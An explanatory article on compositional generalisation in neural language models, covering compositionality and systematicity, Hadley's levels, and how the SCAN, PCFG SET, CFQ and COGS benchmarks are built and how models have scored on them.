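# Compositional generalisation as a test of language understanding in neural networks, and what it implies for robustness

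## What compositionality and systematicity mean

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar words and structures. A person who knows what "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" mean can understand "the cat is asleep" on first hearing it. Researchers in natural language processing have built many tests of whether neural networks can do the same. They have used the results as evidence in an older dispute, which began among philosophers and cognitive scientists, over whether such networks understand language. Some also expect models that combine familiar parts correctly to need less training data, be easier to interpret and better resist attempts to fool them.

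### The principle of compositionality

According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Precedents go back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. The modern form comes from Richard Montague, who saw no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians (Nefdt and Potts, 2024, *Compositionality*).

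Montague's version is mathematical. It treats syntax as an algebra, which here means a set of expressions together with rules that build larger expressions out of smaller ones. One such rule takes "Caesar" and "conquered Gaul" and returns "Caesar conquered Gaul". Meanings form a second algebra, with operations of its own. A function m assigns each expression its meaning, and the language is compositional if m is a homomorphism, a map that preserves structure. For every syntactic rule F there must be an operation G on meanings such that

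m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

The left side is the meaning we get by building the expression and then interpreting it, and the right side is the meaning we get by interpreting the parts and then combining their meanings. In a compositional language, the two are equal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) uses the example "Caesar conquered Gaul". "Caesar" stands for the man, "Gaul" for the region, and "conquered" for a function that takes a conqueror and a thing conquered and returns true or false. One syntactic rule joins "conquered" to "Gaul", and the matching operation on meanings fills one slot of the function with Gaul, giving the set of everyone who conquered Gaul. Another rule joins "Caesar" to that phrase, and its matching operation checks whether Caesar belongs to the set. He does, so the sentence is true. The same steps make "Cicero conquered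 Gaul" false. "Gaul conquered Caesar" is also false. It has the same three words as the first sentence, but the names fill different slots.

If a sentence's meaning were just its truth value, every true sentence would mean the same thing. Semanticists therefore often treat the meaning of a sentence as a function from possible situations to truth values, and the meanings of its parts still combine by the same steps.

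Real languages do not fit the principle neatly. Nobody could work out the idiomatic meaning of "pull strings" from "pull" and "strings". "Red" does not mean quite the same thing in "red wine" as in "red onion", an example from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models. There is also a formal difficulty, because the logician Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that any assignment of meanings to a language's expressions can be made compositional by replacing the syntactic rules. Wlodek Zadrozny showed in 1994 that replacing the meanings gives a similar result. Whether something is compositional therefore has a definite answer only once the grammar and the meanings are fixed, so anyone who wants to test a neural network has to fix both before the test begins.

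### Systematicity, productivity and compositional generalisation

Compositionality is a property of a language or another system of representations, while systematicity is a property of its users. Someone who can understand one expression can also understand its recombinations, so an English speaker who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn made systematicity central to their argument that human thought has a combinatorial structure that connectionist models, as neural networks were then known, did not provide.

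Systematicity does not strictly require a compositional language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone might understand "the dog is awake" partly by relying on whole sentences they already understand, such as "the dog is asleep". How far systematicity extends is also unclear, since people who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" may well hesitate over "within a watch".

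Productivity, in its older and broader sense, is the ability to understand expressions one has never encountered. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word more narrowly, for the ability to handle expressions longer or more deeply nested than any encountered before. For example, a listener who has heard nothing more complicated than "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" can still understand "Jane thinks that Bob knows that Mary saw Tom". The narrow sense separates length from recombination, which is useful because a learner could swap the names in three-word sentences without error and still fail when a single clause is added.

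Compositional generalisation is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that the learner met in training, so it is always relative to the training data. In SCAN, a dataset of invented commands, one test requires a network to carry out "run twice and jump" when its training included "look twice and jump" but "run" only as a command by itself. The same command would not test compositional generalisation in a network that had already seen it in training. For this reason, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that nobody can judge a model's systematicity without knowing what the parts are and where they occurred in training.

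### Hadley's three levels

New combinations of words differ in how far they depart from the training sentences. The computer scientist Robert Hadley graded them by which grammatical positions each word had occupied in training. His scale is best known from a 1994 article, but an earlier version appeared in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (Hadley, 1992).

| Level | Training sentences include | Test sentence | What is new |
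|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John", "Mary loves Jim" | "Mary loves John" | The pairing of Mary as subject with John as object |
| Quasi | "Jane saw Tom", "Mary saw Jane", "Bob knows that Jane saw Mary" | "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" | Mary as subject and Tom as object inside an embedded clause |
| Strong | "Mary loves John", "Mary loves Jim", "John loves Jim" | "John loves Mary" | Mary as object, in any kind of sentence |

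A weakly systematic learner can handle test sentences only if every word appeared in training in every position it occupies in the test. A quasi-systematic learner can also handle sentences with embedded clauses, provided that each word in the embedded clause appeared in the same position in some simple sentence during training. A strongly systematic learner can use a word in a position where it never appeared in training.

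Hadley thought that people are strongly systematic from early childhood, and gave the example of a girl at the zoo. She asks what an otter is, and her mother points and says "this is an otter". Soon the girl says that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard the word used as the subject of a sentence.

The definition of the strong level became stricter over time. In 1992 simple sentences were enough. *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning* (Hadley and Hayward, 1995) required the learner to assign the right meanings to embedded sentences as well, and the restriction on positions had to apply to a significant fraction of the vocabulary. Hadley and Hayward also built a network that met this standard. Only four of its twelve nouns appeared as both subject and object in training, yet it correctly interpreted thousands of sentences with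 the other eight in new positions. However, they had given the network ready-made units for the roles of agent, action and patient, and for tying words to those roles. Most of the networks in the later debate have no such units and must learn any structure they have from examples.

### How neural language models learn from examples

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Words enter as lists of numbers (vectors), each layer transforms them, and the last layer produces an answer. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the correct ones over many examples, repeatedly making small changes to the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes grammar rules into the network. If it comes to behave as though it had such rules, that is because doing so reduced the error on the training examples.

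A sequence-to-sequence model maps one string of symbols to another, for instance "Caesar conquered Gaul" to the logical formula conquered(Caesar, Gaul). One part of the network encodes the input as vectors. Another part writes the output one symbol at a time, using those vectors and the symbols it has already written. Training on each pair adjusts the weights to make the correct next symbol more probable.

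The Transformer is the network design behind most current language models. Its central operation is attention, which *Contextualized Word Senses* (Gamallo, 2023) illustrates with the sentence "Give me love not money". Each word starts as a vector that encodes the word and its position. The network multiplies that vector by each of three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "love", it scores each of the five words by taking the dot product of the query for "love" with that word's key. It then adds up the five value vectors, giving more weight to words with higher scores. In Gamallo's illustration, "Give" and "money" score highest because "love" is the object of "Give" and plays the same role as "money". A Transformer runs many such operations in parallel and stacks them in layers. Each operation uses the same matrices at every position in the sentence, and no step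 refers to subjects or objects.

Pretraining means training a model on a very large, general body of text before it is applied to any particular task. Many models are pretrained to predict the next word, which requires no human labelling because the text itself contains the correct answers. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, this can teach more than word frequencies because predicting the next word of a document well may require working out what a pronoun refers to, or translating. Developers can then adapt the model to a task such as semantic parsing (translating sentences into formal representations of their meaning) by training it further on examples or by putting instructions and examples in its input.

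Researchers test whether any of these models has learned its task by giving it items it did not train on. For decades, they usually shuffled a dataset and set part of it aside for testing. These test items are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution items come from a source that differs in some known way. One way to produce them is a compositional split, which keeps certain combinations out of the training set.

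Tests on random splits can give very different results from tests on data that differs from the training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed over 400 papers on generalisation. Scores on GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. Over roughly the same period, researchers found that models with excellent scores on random splits relied on memorised material or shallow cues, and failed once the test data differed from the training data.

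Hadley's analysis of an early network shows why. The psychologists Mark St. John and James McClelland had trained it on sentences made from ten nouns and ten verbs, in active and passive forms, which allows 2,000 sentences. They trained on 1,750 and tested on the other 250, and the network assigned the right meaning to 97% of the new ones. But each noun occurs in each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. For the training set to lack a noun in a given position, all 200 of those sentences would have to be among the 250 test sentences, which practically never happens in a random draw. The 97% was therefore evidence only of weak systematicity, because the test could not have detected anything stronger.

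Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, explained why a network might do well on such a test and fail on a harder one. Suppose a simple network has a separate output unit for each word in each position, and "John" never occurs as a subject in training. The unit for John-as-subject should then be off in every training example, so the data contain no example of when it should switch on. Training on John as object does not help, because it adjusts other weights. A Transformer shares its matrices across positions and so avoids this particular problem. But many different settings of the weights can still fit the training data equally well and give different outputs for combinations missing from the data, and a random test set has hardly any items on which those outputs differ.

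### Four claims about compositional generalisation

The strongest claim about compositionality is that understanding language requires it. According to Hupkes and colleagues, researchers who study compositional generalisation assume that correctly understanding language includes grasping its compositional structure, so a model that grasps this structure should handle any new input it generates. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, count compositionality among the core ingredients of such machines. Gamallo calls systematic compositional routines essential to processing natural language and contrasts them with a language model's reliance on prediction from context.

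Compositionality is also said to improve sample efficiency, meaning that a model needs fewer training examples to reach a given level of performance. Lake and colleagues observe that children may need only a few examples to grasp a word like "hairbrush", while a standard dataset for recognising handwritten digits supplies 6,000 examples of each digit. They attribute the human advantage partly to compositionality, because a learner who can build a new concept from known parts has less to learn. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* also lists data-efficiency among the properties that compositionality encourages, and Gamallo, citing Lake and colleagues, names the lack of compositionality as a main reason networks need so much data.

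The same passage of the 2021 report lists interpretability, meaning how far people can work out what a model is doing and why. It connects this with modular design, which lets people inspect a model's separate parts and what passes between them. Gamallo makes a related point about systems that build the meaning of a phrase by applying explicit rules to its grammatical parts. A reader can follow each operation in such a system, whereas the many vectors that a Transformer computes for a single word have no such interpretation.

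The last claim is that compositional models would better resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model err, usually without misleading people. The 2021 report suggests only that compositionality may be key to out-of-distribution generalisation. Gamallo comes closer to the claim, though more through the order of the argument than by stating it directly. Gamallo blames the networks' need for large amounts of data on their lack of compositionality, adds that adversarial examples easily fool them even with all that data, and then proposes making networks more compositional to address both weaknesses.

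## How a test of compositional generalisation is built

A test needs a fixed grammar, fixed meanings and known training data, so researchers usually invent a small language, or write rules for a fragment of English, and generate the data themselves. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) adds that results on ordinary text are hard to interpret, because a model may fail when the text gives it too little reason to learn the rules, or succeed by using memory or rough heuristics. In an invented language without idioms, the rules alone determine every correct answer.

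The tester first chooses a vocabulary and two sets of rules, one that builds expressions and one that gives each expression its meaning. The meaning takes a form that a program can check, such as a sequence of actions or a database query. A program then generates every expression with its meaning, or a large sample if the rules allow infinitely many. Next, the tester puts certain combinations only in the test set, making sure that every part still occurs in training. Finally, the tester trains a network on the training pairs and compares its outputs on the test inputs with the correct ones.

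The usual score is the percentage of outputs that match the correct one exactly, so an output with one wrong symbol out of forty scores the same as one with all forty wrong. Results also vary with a network's random starting weights, so testers typically train each network three to five times and report the average.

### Generating commands and withholding some

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a dataset that pairs commands in simplified English with the actions that carry them out. It has 13 words and 6 actions. The verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" each name one action, and "turn left" and "turn right" name the other two, LTURN and RTURN. The remaining words modify or join commands by fixed rules.

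| Command | Actions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP | Turn once, then act |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP | Turn twice, then act |
| jump around left | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP | Turn and act, four times |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP | Do it two times ("thrice": three times) |
| jump and walk | JUMP WALK | Carry out the commands in the order given |
| jump after walk | WALK JUMP | Carry out the second command first |

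The rules apply to phrases as well as single words. In "jump opposite left after walk around left", the phrase "walk around left" translates to LTURN WALK four times, "jump opposite left" translates to LTURN LTURN JUMP, and "after" puts the walking first. The correct output has eleven actions.

The grammar yields 34 basic phrases, such as "jump", "turn left" and "walk around right". Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 commands without a conjunction. Any two of these 102 can combine through "and" or "after", which adds 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,808 more. SCAN consists of all 20,910 commands.

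Lake and Baroni first divided the commands at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. One test command, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", was new, but each half of it appeared 83 times in training. They also trained on much smaller random samples, but the test commands were still close to the training commands. A 2% sample holds about 418 commands, most of which join two of the 102 commands that have no conjunction. Every conjunction-free command in the test set, alone or as half of a longer one, also occurred in this training sample, on average 8 times. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split tests only weak systematicity, because even a small sample probably contains each phrase in each position.

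The length split separates commands by the number of actions they require. The training set contains all 16,990 commands that take up to 22 actions, and the test set contains the other 3,920, which take 24 to 48. One test command is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25. Lake and Baroni measured length in actions instead of words because commands never exceed nine words, while the four-word command "jump around left thrice" already takes 24 actions. For the same reason, the training set never includes "walk", "look", "run" or "jump" modified by both "around" and "thrice", so the split withholds this combination from training as well as longer action sequences. Vegner and colleagues class it as a test of productivity that requires at least quasi-systematicity.

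The held-out verb split comes closest to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity. Training includes "jump" by itself and every command that does not contain "jump". The test set consists of the 7,706 other commands with "jump" that the grammar generates, such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". Lake and Baroni made "jump" about 10% of the items presented in training to make sure that the networks learned the word. To pass, a network has to use "jump" before "twice", after "and" and in other positions where it never appeared in training. Vegner and colleagues therefore describe the split as aiming at strong systematicity, but without the embedded clauses that Hadley's full definition requires. SCAN lacks these because it has no rule that can nest one command inside another of the same kind indefinitely.

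Lake and Baroni ran the same design with "turn left" as the withheld command, and the best networks scored about 90%, against about 1% for "jump". The action LTURN occurs throughout the training outputs, because commands like "walk left" require it, so a network sees how it combines with other actions. The action JUMP occurs only as the answer to "jump". Two splits built the same way can therefore give a network very different amounts of evidence about the withheld command.

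Arguably, a network that has seen "jump" only in isolation has no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Lake and Baroni granted this, and in a further experiment they added up to 32 composed commands with "jump" to the training set. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), which they wrote with João Loula, replaced the isolated verb with new arrangements of familiar words. For example, the network has seen "jump", "around" and "right" in training and has to interpret the new phrase "jump around right".

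### Testing five properties separately

People mean several things when they call a model compositional, and a single train-test split cannot distinguish them. Hupkes, Dankers and their co-authors collected five properties from philosophy and linguistics and wrote a test for each. Their language, PCFG SET, consists of instructions for editing strings of letters. PCFG stands for "probabilistic context-free grammar", a grammar whose rules have probabilities, so a program can generate expressions by choosing rules at random.

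Six of the operations take one string. `repeat A B` gives A B A B, and `echo A B` repeats only the last letter, giving A B B. `copy` leaves a string as it is, `reverse` turns it around, `swap` exchanges the first and last letters, and `shift` moves the first letter to the end. Another four take two strings separated by a comma: `append` joins them in order, `prepend` joins them in the opposite order, and `remove_first` and `remove_second` each delete one of them. Operations can nest, and the innermost applies first, so `append swap F G H , repeat I J` gives H G F I J I J.

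Instructions can be nested without limit, so a dataset can contain only a sample of them. Hupkes and colleagues generated about 100,000, adjusting the sampling probabilities until the instructions matched the English sentences of a translation corpus in length and depth of nesting. They built the arguments from an alphabet of 520 symbols and never used the same string twice, so memorising strings is a poor strategy.

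**Systematicity.** Hupkes and colleagues chose four pairs of operations, including `repeat remove_second`, and removed from training every instruction in which the first operation of a pair comes directly before the second. The instruction `reverse repeat remove_second A B , C D` can therefore occur only in the test set, while `repeat reverse remove_second A B , C D` may occur in training. The network still sees every operation many times during training, in many positions. According to Vegner and colleagues, this appears to be a test of weak systematicity on Hadley's scale, because most operations will have occurred in training in most of the positions where the test puts them.

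**Productivity.** Training instructions contain up to eight operations, and test instructions contain nine to 35. A nine-operation test item could be `reverse copy echo swap shift copy reverse echo copy A B C`, whose answer is C C A B C. Vegner and colleagues judge that the test requires at least quasi-systematicity, and that some items may require strong systematicity. The split is based on the number of operations in the input, unlike SCAN's length split, which is based on the length of the output.

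**Substitutivity.** Under the principle of substitutivity in philosophical logic, replacing part of an expression with a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged. Hupkes and colleagues gave four operations a synonym, such as `repeat_syn` for `repeat`. A network should give the same answer to `append swap F G H , repeat_syn I J` as to the version with `repeat`. In one condition, the synonym replaces the original in half of its occurrences, so the two words appear in the same contexts. In a harder condition, the synonym appears in only 0.1% of training items, always as the sole operation, as in `repeat_syn A B C`.

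This test uses a consistency score, the percentage of cases where a network's two outputs are identical, whether or not they are correct. A network can therefore score well while making many mistakes, if it makes the same ones with either word. Two outputs can also match because both are correct, so Hupkes and colleagues calculated consistency separately for the items where at least one output was wrong.

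**Localism.** An operation on meanings is local if the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts, regardless of how those meanings were built. Arithmetic is local because 14 − (2 + 3) has the same value as 14 − 5. To test for this, Hupkes and colleagues make a network work through an instruction in stages. For `echo append C , prepend B , A`, the network first gets `prepend B , A` and should answer A B. It then gets `append C , A B` and should answer C A B, and finally `echo C A B`, whose answer is C A B B. If the network gives a different answer when it gets the full instruction at once, it does not compute the whole from the answers to its parts. The score again measures consistency.

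**Overgeneralisation.** Children who say "goed" instead of "went" are applying a rule to an exception, which suggests that they have learned the rule. Hupkes and colleagues planted exceptions in the training data. By the rules, `reverse echo A B C` should give C C B A, but they changed the answer to A B C C. During training they recorded how often the network gave the rule's answer to these items, and they took the highest percentage as the score. A high score means that the network followed the rule despite the exceptions in its training data. This happens only if the exceptions are rare enough, so Hupkes and colleagues varied their frequency from 0.01% to 0.5% of the occurrences of the less common operation in the pair.

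The five properties are not equally reasonable to require of someone who speaks a natural language, and Hupkes and colleagues do not present them as a list of what a model should do. Localism is especially doubtful for English. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave an example of two sentences that are true in every possible situation. If the meaning of a sentence is a function from situations to truth values, the two have the same meaning, yet Peter may believe one and not the other. The meaning of "Peter thinks that" followed by a sentence therefore seems to depend on how that sentence is built as well as on what it means.

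### Measuring how new the combinations are

Testers who withhold long outputs or one verb from training rely on intuition about which division of the data tests composition. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) replaced that intuition with a quantity that a program can calculate for any division and then maximise. Their co-author van Zee (2020), in a blog post of the same name, described the problem as having several useful experiments to choose from and no clear way to tell which one measures compositionality better.

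Keysers and colleagues built a dataset called Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It has 239,357 English questions, largely about films, each paired with a query in the database language SPARQL that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a public knowledge base. One question is "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" A program builds the questions and queries from 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN. It fills in names for which Freebase holds an answer, and discards the question if it finds none. For the experiments, the researchers replaced the names with placeholders, so a network is given "Was M0 a screenwriter" and does not have to learn to recognise people and films.

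The program also records which rules it used to generate each question and how they depended on each other. An atom is a single rule, and a compound is any connected group of rule applications in this record. Informally, the verb "directed" and the pattern "Who [verb] [film]?" are atoms, and "Who directed [film]?" is a compound. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" The test questions use the same verbs, patterns and names as the training questions, but each verb appears with a different pattern.

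A good division, on this approach, has similar atoms and different compounds in the two sets. Without similar atoms, a low score might mean only that the network had seen too little of some word. To measure similarity, the program lists the atoms (or the compounds) and calculates what share of the total each one has in the training set, p₁, p₂ and so on, and in the test set, q₁, q₂ and so on. The similarity of the two distributions P and Q is the Chernoff coefficient

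C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The divergence is 1 − C_α. If the two distributions are identical, each term equals pₖ, the terms add up to 1, and the divergence is 0. If the sets have nothing in common, every term contains a zero and the divergence is 1.

Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. At 0.5, the formula treats the training and test sets alike, and any mismatch in frequency raises the divergence. This suits atoms, whose frequencies should match across the two sets. At 0.1, a compound's share of the training set hardly matters unless it is zero or tiny, because raising a share to the power 0.1 turns 0.5 into 0.93 and 0.01 into 0.63, but leaves 0 at 0. The compound measure therefore depends mostly on whether a compound appeared in training at all.

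To illustrate the difference, suppose we count just three compounds, and the verb "edited" occurs in training only in other kinds of question.

| Compound | Share in training | Share in test set A | Share in test set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed [film]? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Who produced [film]? | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Who edited [film]? | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Divergence with α = 0.1 | | 0.153 | 0.875 |
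| Divergence with α = 0.5 | | 0.400 | 0.700 |

With α = 0.1, the similarity between the training set and test set A is 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9, or about 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847, so the divergence is 0.153. For test set B, only the first term is nonzero, so the divergence is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The most common compound in test set A is rare in training, while the most common one in test set B is absent from it, and setting α to 0.1 gives these two cases very different divergences. With α = 0.5, the divergences are much closer together, and a test set counts as fairly divergent even if all its compounds appear in training.

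A large compound contains many smaller ones, so counting them all equally would count the same novelty many times. The program therefore gives a compound less weight when a greater share of its occurrences fall inside one particular larger compound. If all of them do, its weight is zero.

The search for a division starts with an empty training set and an empty test set. The program adds one example at a time, alternating between the sets to keep their sizes in proportion, and each time picks the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes examples, in case early choices are keeping it from getting closer to those targets. Since it picks the first example at random, repeating the search gives different divisions. Keysers and colleagues limited atom divergence to 0.02 and made compound divergence as high as they could. They call the results maximum compound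 divergence (MCD) splits, and made three each for CFQ and SCAN.

| Division | CFQ: atoms | CFQ: compounds | SCAN: atoms | SCAN: compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| By output length | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| By output pattern | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
| Three MCD splits | 0.020 | 0.694–0.713 | 0.014–0.020 | 0.734–0.736 |

The pattern split puts all questions whose queries have the same shape in the same set, so every shape in the test set is new. Its compound divergence on CFQ is still almost zero, probably because the measure is based on smaller pieces of the query, and a new shape can be made entirely of familiar pieces. The length split exceeds the limit on atom divergence, so a network may fail on it because of unfamiliar atom frequencies as well as new compounds.

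MCD splits are harder to interpret than SCAN's held-out verb, where it is clear what the network has not seen. In an MCD split, a given compound may occur only in training, only in the test set or in both, and random samples of the two sets look much alike to a reader. Test questions also tend to be longer than training questions, though the difference is smaller than in a split by length. Compound divergence measures how much the combinations differ overall, but it does not identify a linguistic ability that the test isolates. Hadley's levels do not apply directly either, because the search used to build the split tracks combinations of rules and ignores the positions a word has occupied.

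Tuning means trying several settings, such as a network's size and learning rate, and keeping the best. Keysers and colleagues also point out that if researchers tune on examples with the same unusual combinations as the test set, information about the test leaks into the settings. Keysers and colleagues therefore tuned on a random split, which keeps the kind of novelty in the test hidden until the end.

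The method needs a record of how each example was constructed, which ordinary datasets lack. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) instead uses only the outputs, which are formal expressions with a known structure, so the questions can be in people's own words. In the query longest(river), the atoms are "longest" and "river", and the compound is the whole query. A program swaps pairs of examples between the training and test sets for as long as this raises the compound divergence, while keeping every atom in training at least once, which is a looser requirement on atoms than CFQ's.

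### Withholding grammatical patterns in English

SCAN and PCFG SET cover very little of what English grammar does, and CFQ covers only questions. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, wrote a grammar for a larger fragment, whose sentence types make up 70–80% of naturally occurring English sentences by one count. The network translates each sentence into a logical form, so the task is semantic parsing. For "A cat smiled" the logical form is

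cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁).

The number attached to each x is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from zero. In the formula, x₁ is a cat, and x₂ is an event of smiling whose agent, the one who smiles, is x₁. The theme of an event is the thing that undergoes it, and an asterisk marks a noun with "the".

For COGS, Kim and Linzen generated 30,000 sentences and used 24,000 for training, 3,000 for development and 3,000 for an in-distribution test. To the training set they added 140 words in isolation with their meanings, and 15 sentences or words that each provide the only exposure to some item. A separate generalisation set has 21,000 sentences, 1,000 for each of 21 kinds of gap in the training data. A model trains once on COGS and is tested on all 21 kinds, whereas each SCAN split requires a new training set.

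Of these, 18 call for lexical generalisation, in which a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it has not appeared before. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, in "A hedgehog ate the cake":

*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄).

The generalisation set includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", which should become

*baby(x₁); *hedgehog(x₄); like.agent(x₂, x₁) AND like.theme(x₂, x₄).

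The training set has many sentences with this structure and other nouns as objects. The network has to treat "hedgehog" as it treats those nouns, though the word appears in training only as an agent. Other lexical cases concern verbs. For instance, training includes "The crocodile blessed William" but never "bless" in the passive, and the test includes "A muffin was blessed".

Structural generalisation involves new sentence structures built from familiar pieces. In training, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In the generalisation set they modify subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". Replacing individual words in a training sentence could not produce this one. The other two structural cases involve deeper nesting. Training sentences have at most two levels, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and test sentences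 have three to twelve.

Vegner and colleagues conclude that all the cases in COGS require strong systematicity. Kim and Linzen drew several of them from studies of children. Children as young as 20 months can use a noun in a grammatical role in which they have not heard it. In another experiment, children just under three could use an invented verb in the passive after hearing eight different uses of it, all in the active. COGS normally gives a network a single exposure, though Kim and Linzen also made a version with 100.

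Two of the structural cases may require more than people can do. One uses up to twelve levels of nesting, but people can understand only three to five, and corpora rarely contain more than five. Kim and Linzen defend the deeper sentences because they are still grammatical. They attribute people's difficulty to memory limits, which the networks they tested do not share. The other case is modified subjects, which children hear only occasionally. Kim and Linzen counted 13 in a collection of speech to children, compared with more than 100 modified objects. Nobody had tested whether people could interpret a modified subject without ever having encountered one.

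COGS also differs from CFQ in how it defines novelty. Kim and Linzen withhold a combination completely and do not try to match word frequencies across the training and test sets, whereas Keysers and colleagues match the frequencies of atoms and allow some compounds to occur in both. A failure on COGS therefore points to a particular construction, but the words in the withheld combinations are also extremely rare in training, which makes the effects of rarity and novelty hard to separate. Kim and Linzen's version with 100 exposures helps to separate them in the lexical cases. It does not help with modified subjects or deeper nesting, where more sentences with the same word would not supply the missing structure.

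## How neural models have scored, and what raised the scores

### Early scores

Lake and Baroni ran the original SCAN experiments on recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and update a list of numbers after each word. They tried 180 designs, varying the network type, size and use of attention, and trained each one five times. On a random split, the best design got 99.8% of the new commands right. Another scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands, or about 840. Scores on most of the compositional splits were far lower, and later tests on Transformers and on richer datasets showed a similar gap.

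| Test | Networks | In-distribution score (%) | Score on the compositional split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "turn left" withheld | Best recurrent design | 99.8 | 90.3 |
| SCAN, long outputs withheld | Best recurrent design | 99.8 | 20.8 |
| SCAN, "jump" withheld | Best recurrent design | 99.8 | 1.2 |
| SCAN, MCD splits | One recurrent and two Transformer designs | 99.9–100 | 1.1–6.1 |
| CFQ, MCD splits | The same three designs | 97.4–98.5 | 14.9–18.9 |
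| COGS | Two recurrent designs and one Transformer | 96–99 | 16–35 |

In the run of the "jump" experiment that Lake and Baroni examined, the network got only two composed commands right, and both begin with a plain "jump". To see why, they compared the lists of numbers the network computed for different commands, using the cosine, which is 1 for lists pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump twice".

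Even the successful networks made odd errors. In the "turn left" run that Lake and Baroni examined, all 45 errors were on commands that join "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understands both phrases making that mistake.

Lake and Baroni found that accuracy on the length split dropped sharply between commands that take 25 actions and commands that take 26. This is probably partly because the training set never combines "around" with "thrice". About 80% of the test commands contain that combination, according to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020). Every SCAN command that takes exactly 26 actions contains it, while most of those that take 24 or 25 do not. Length itself was also a difficulty. When Lake and Baroni forced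 the networks to produce the correct number of actions, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so the networks had often failed because they stopped too early.

Roberto Dessì and Marco Baroni later tried convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together instead of reading in sequence. These did better than recurrent networks on SCAN, but Hupkes and colleagues note that the convolutional networks' errors were unsystematic, which suggests they had not fully learned any of the rules.

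On CFQ, all three designs that Keysers and colleagues tested scored above 95% on a random split, even with a tenth of the training data, and below 20% on the MCD splits. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Across splits, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for 11–22%. The most common error was leaving out part of the query. For "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", the best network's query omitted "female".

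The COGS scores varied widely between runs of the same design, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points, and between kinds of test item. A Transformer that had seen a verb only in the active interpreted it in the passive almost perfectly in every run, but all the networks scored at or near zero on the structural cases, such as a modified subject or deeper nesting. They failed even at nesting depths that people can manage, and 90.3% of the errors on nested sentences came from ending the output too soon. Kim and Linzen also tried a Transformer five times as large, and it did no better.

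### Adding the missing combinations to the training data

The most direct way to raise the scores is to add some of the missing kinds of example to the training set. When Lake and Baroni added 8 composed commands with "jump", the score on the remaining ones rose from about 1% to 38.3%. With 16 it was 77.8%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The networks could learn to use the verb in composed commands, but they learned gradually from examples. A learner with the rule "to do x twice, do x and then do x again" would not need any composed examples with "jump". Kim and Linzen saw a similar improvement on the lexical cases of COGS when they raised the number of exposures to each word from 1 to 100.

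Adding examples by hand requires knowing in advance which combinations are missing. Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2022) automated the step with a program that infers a grammar from the training pairs, uses it to generate new sentences with their logical forms, and adds these to the training set. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) list the result in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*. T5, a Transformer that Google had pretrained on a large body of web text, scored 89.8% on COGS without the generated examples and 99.5% with them.

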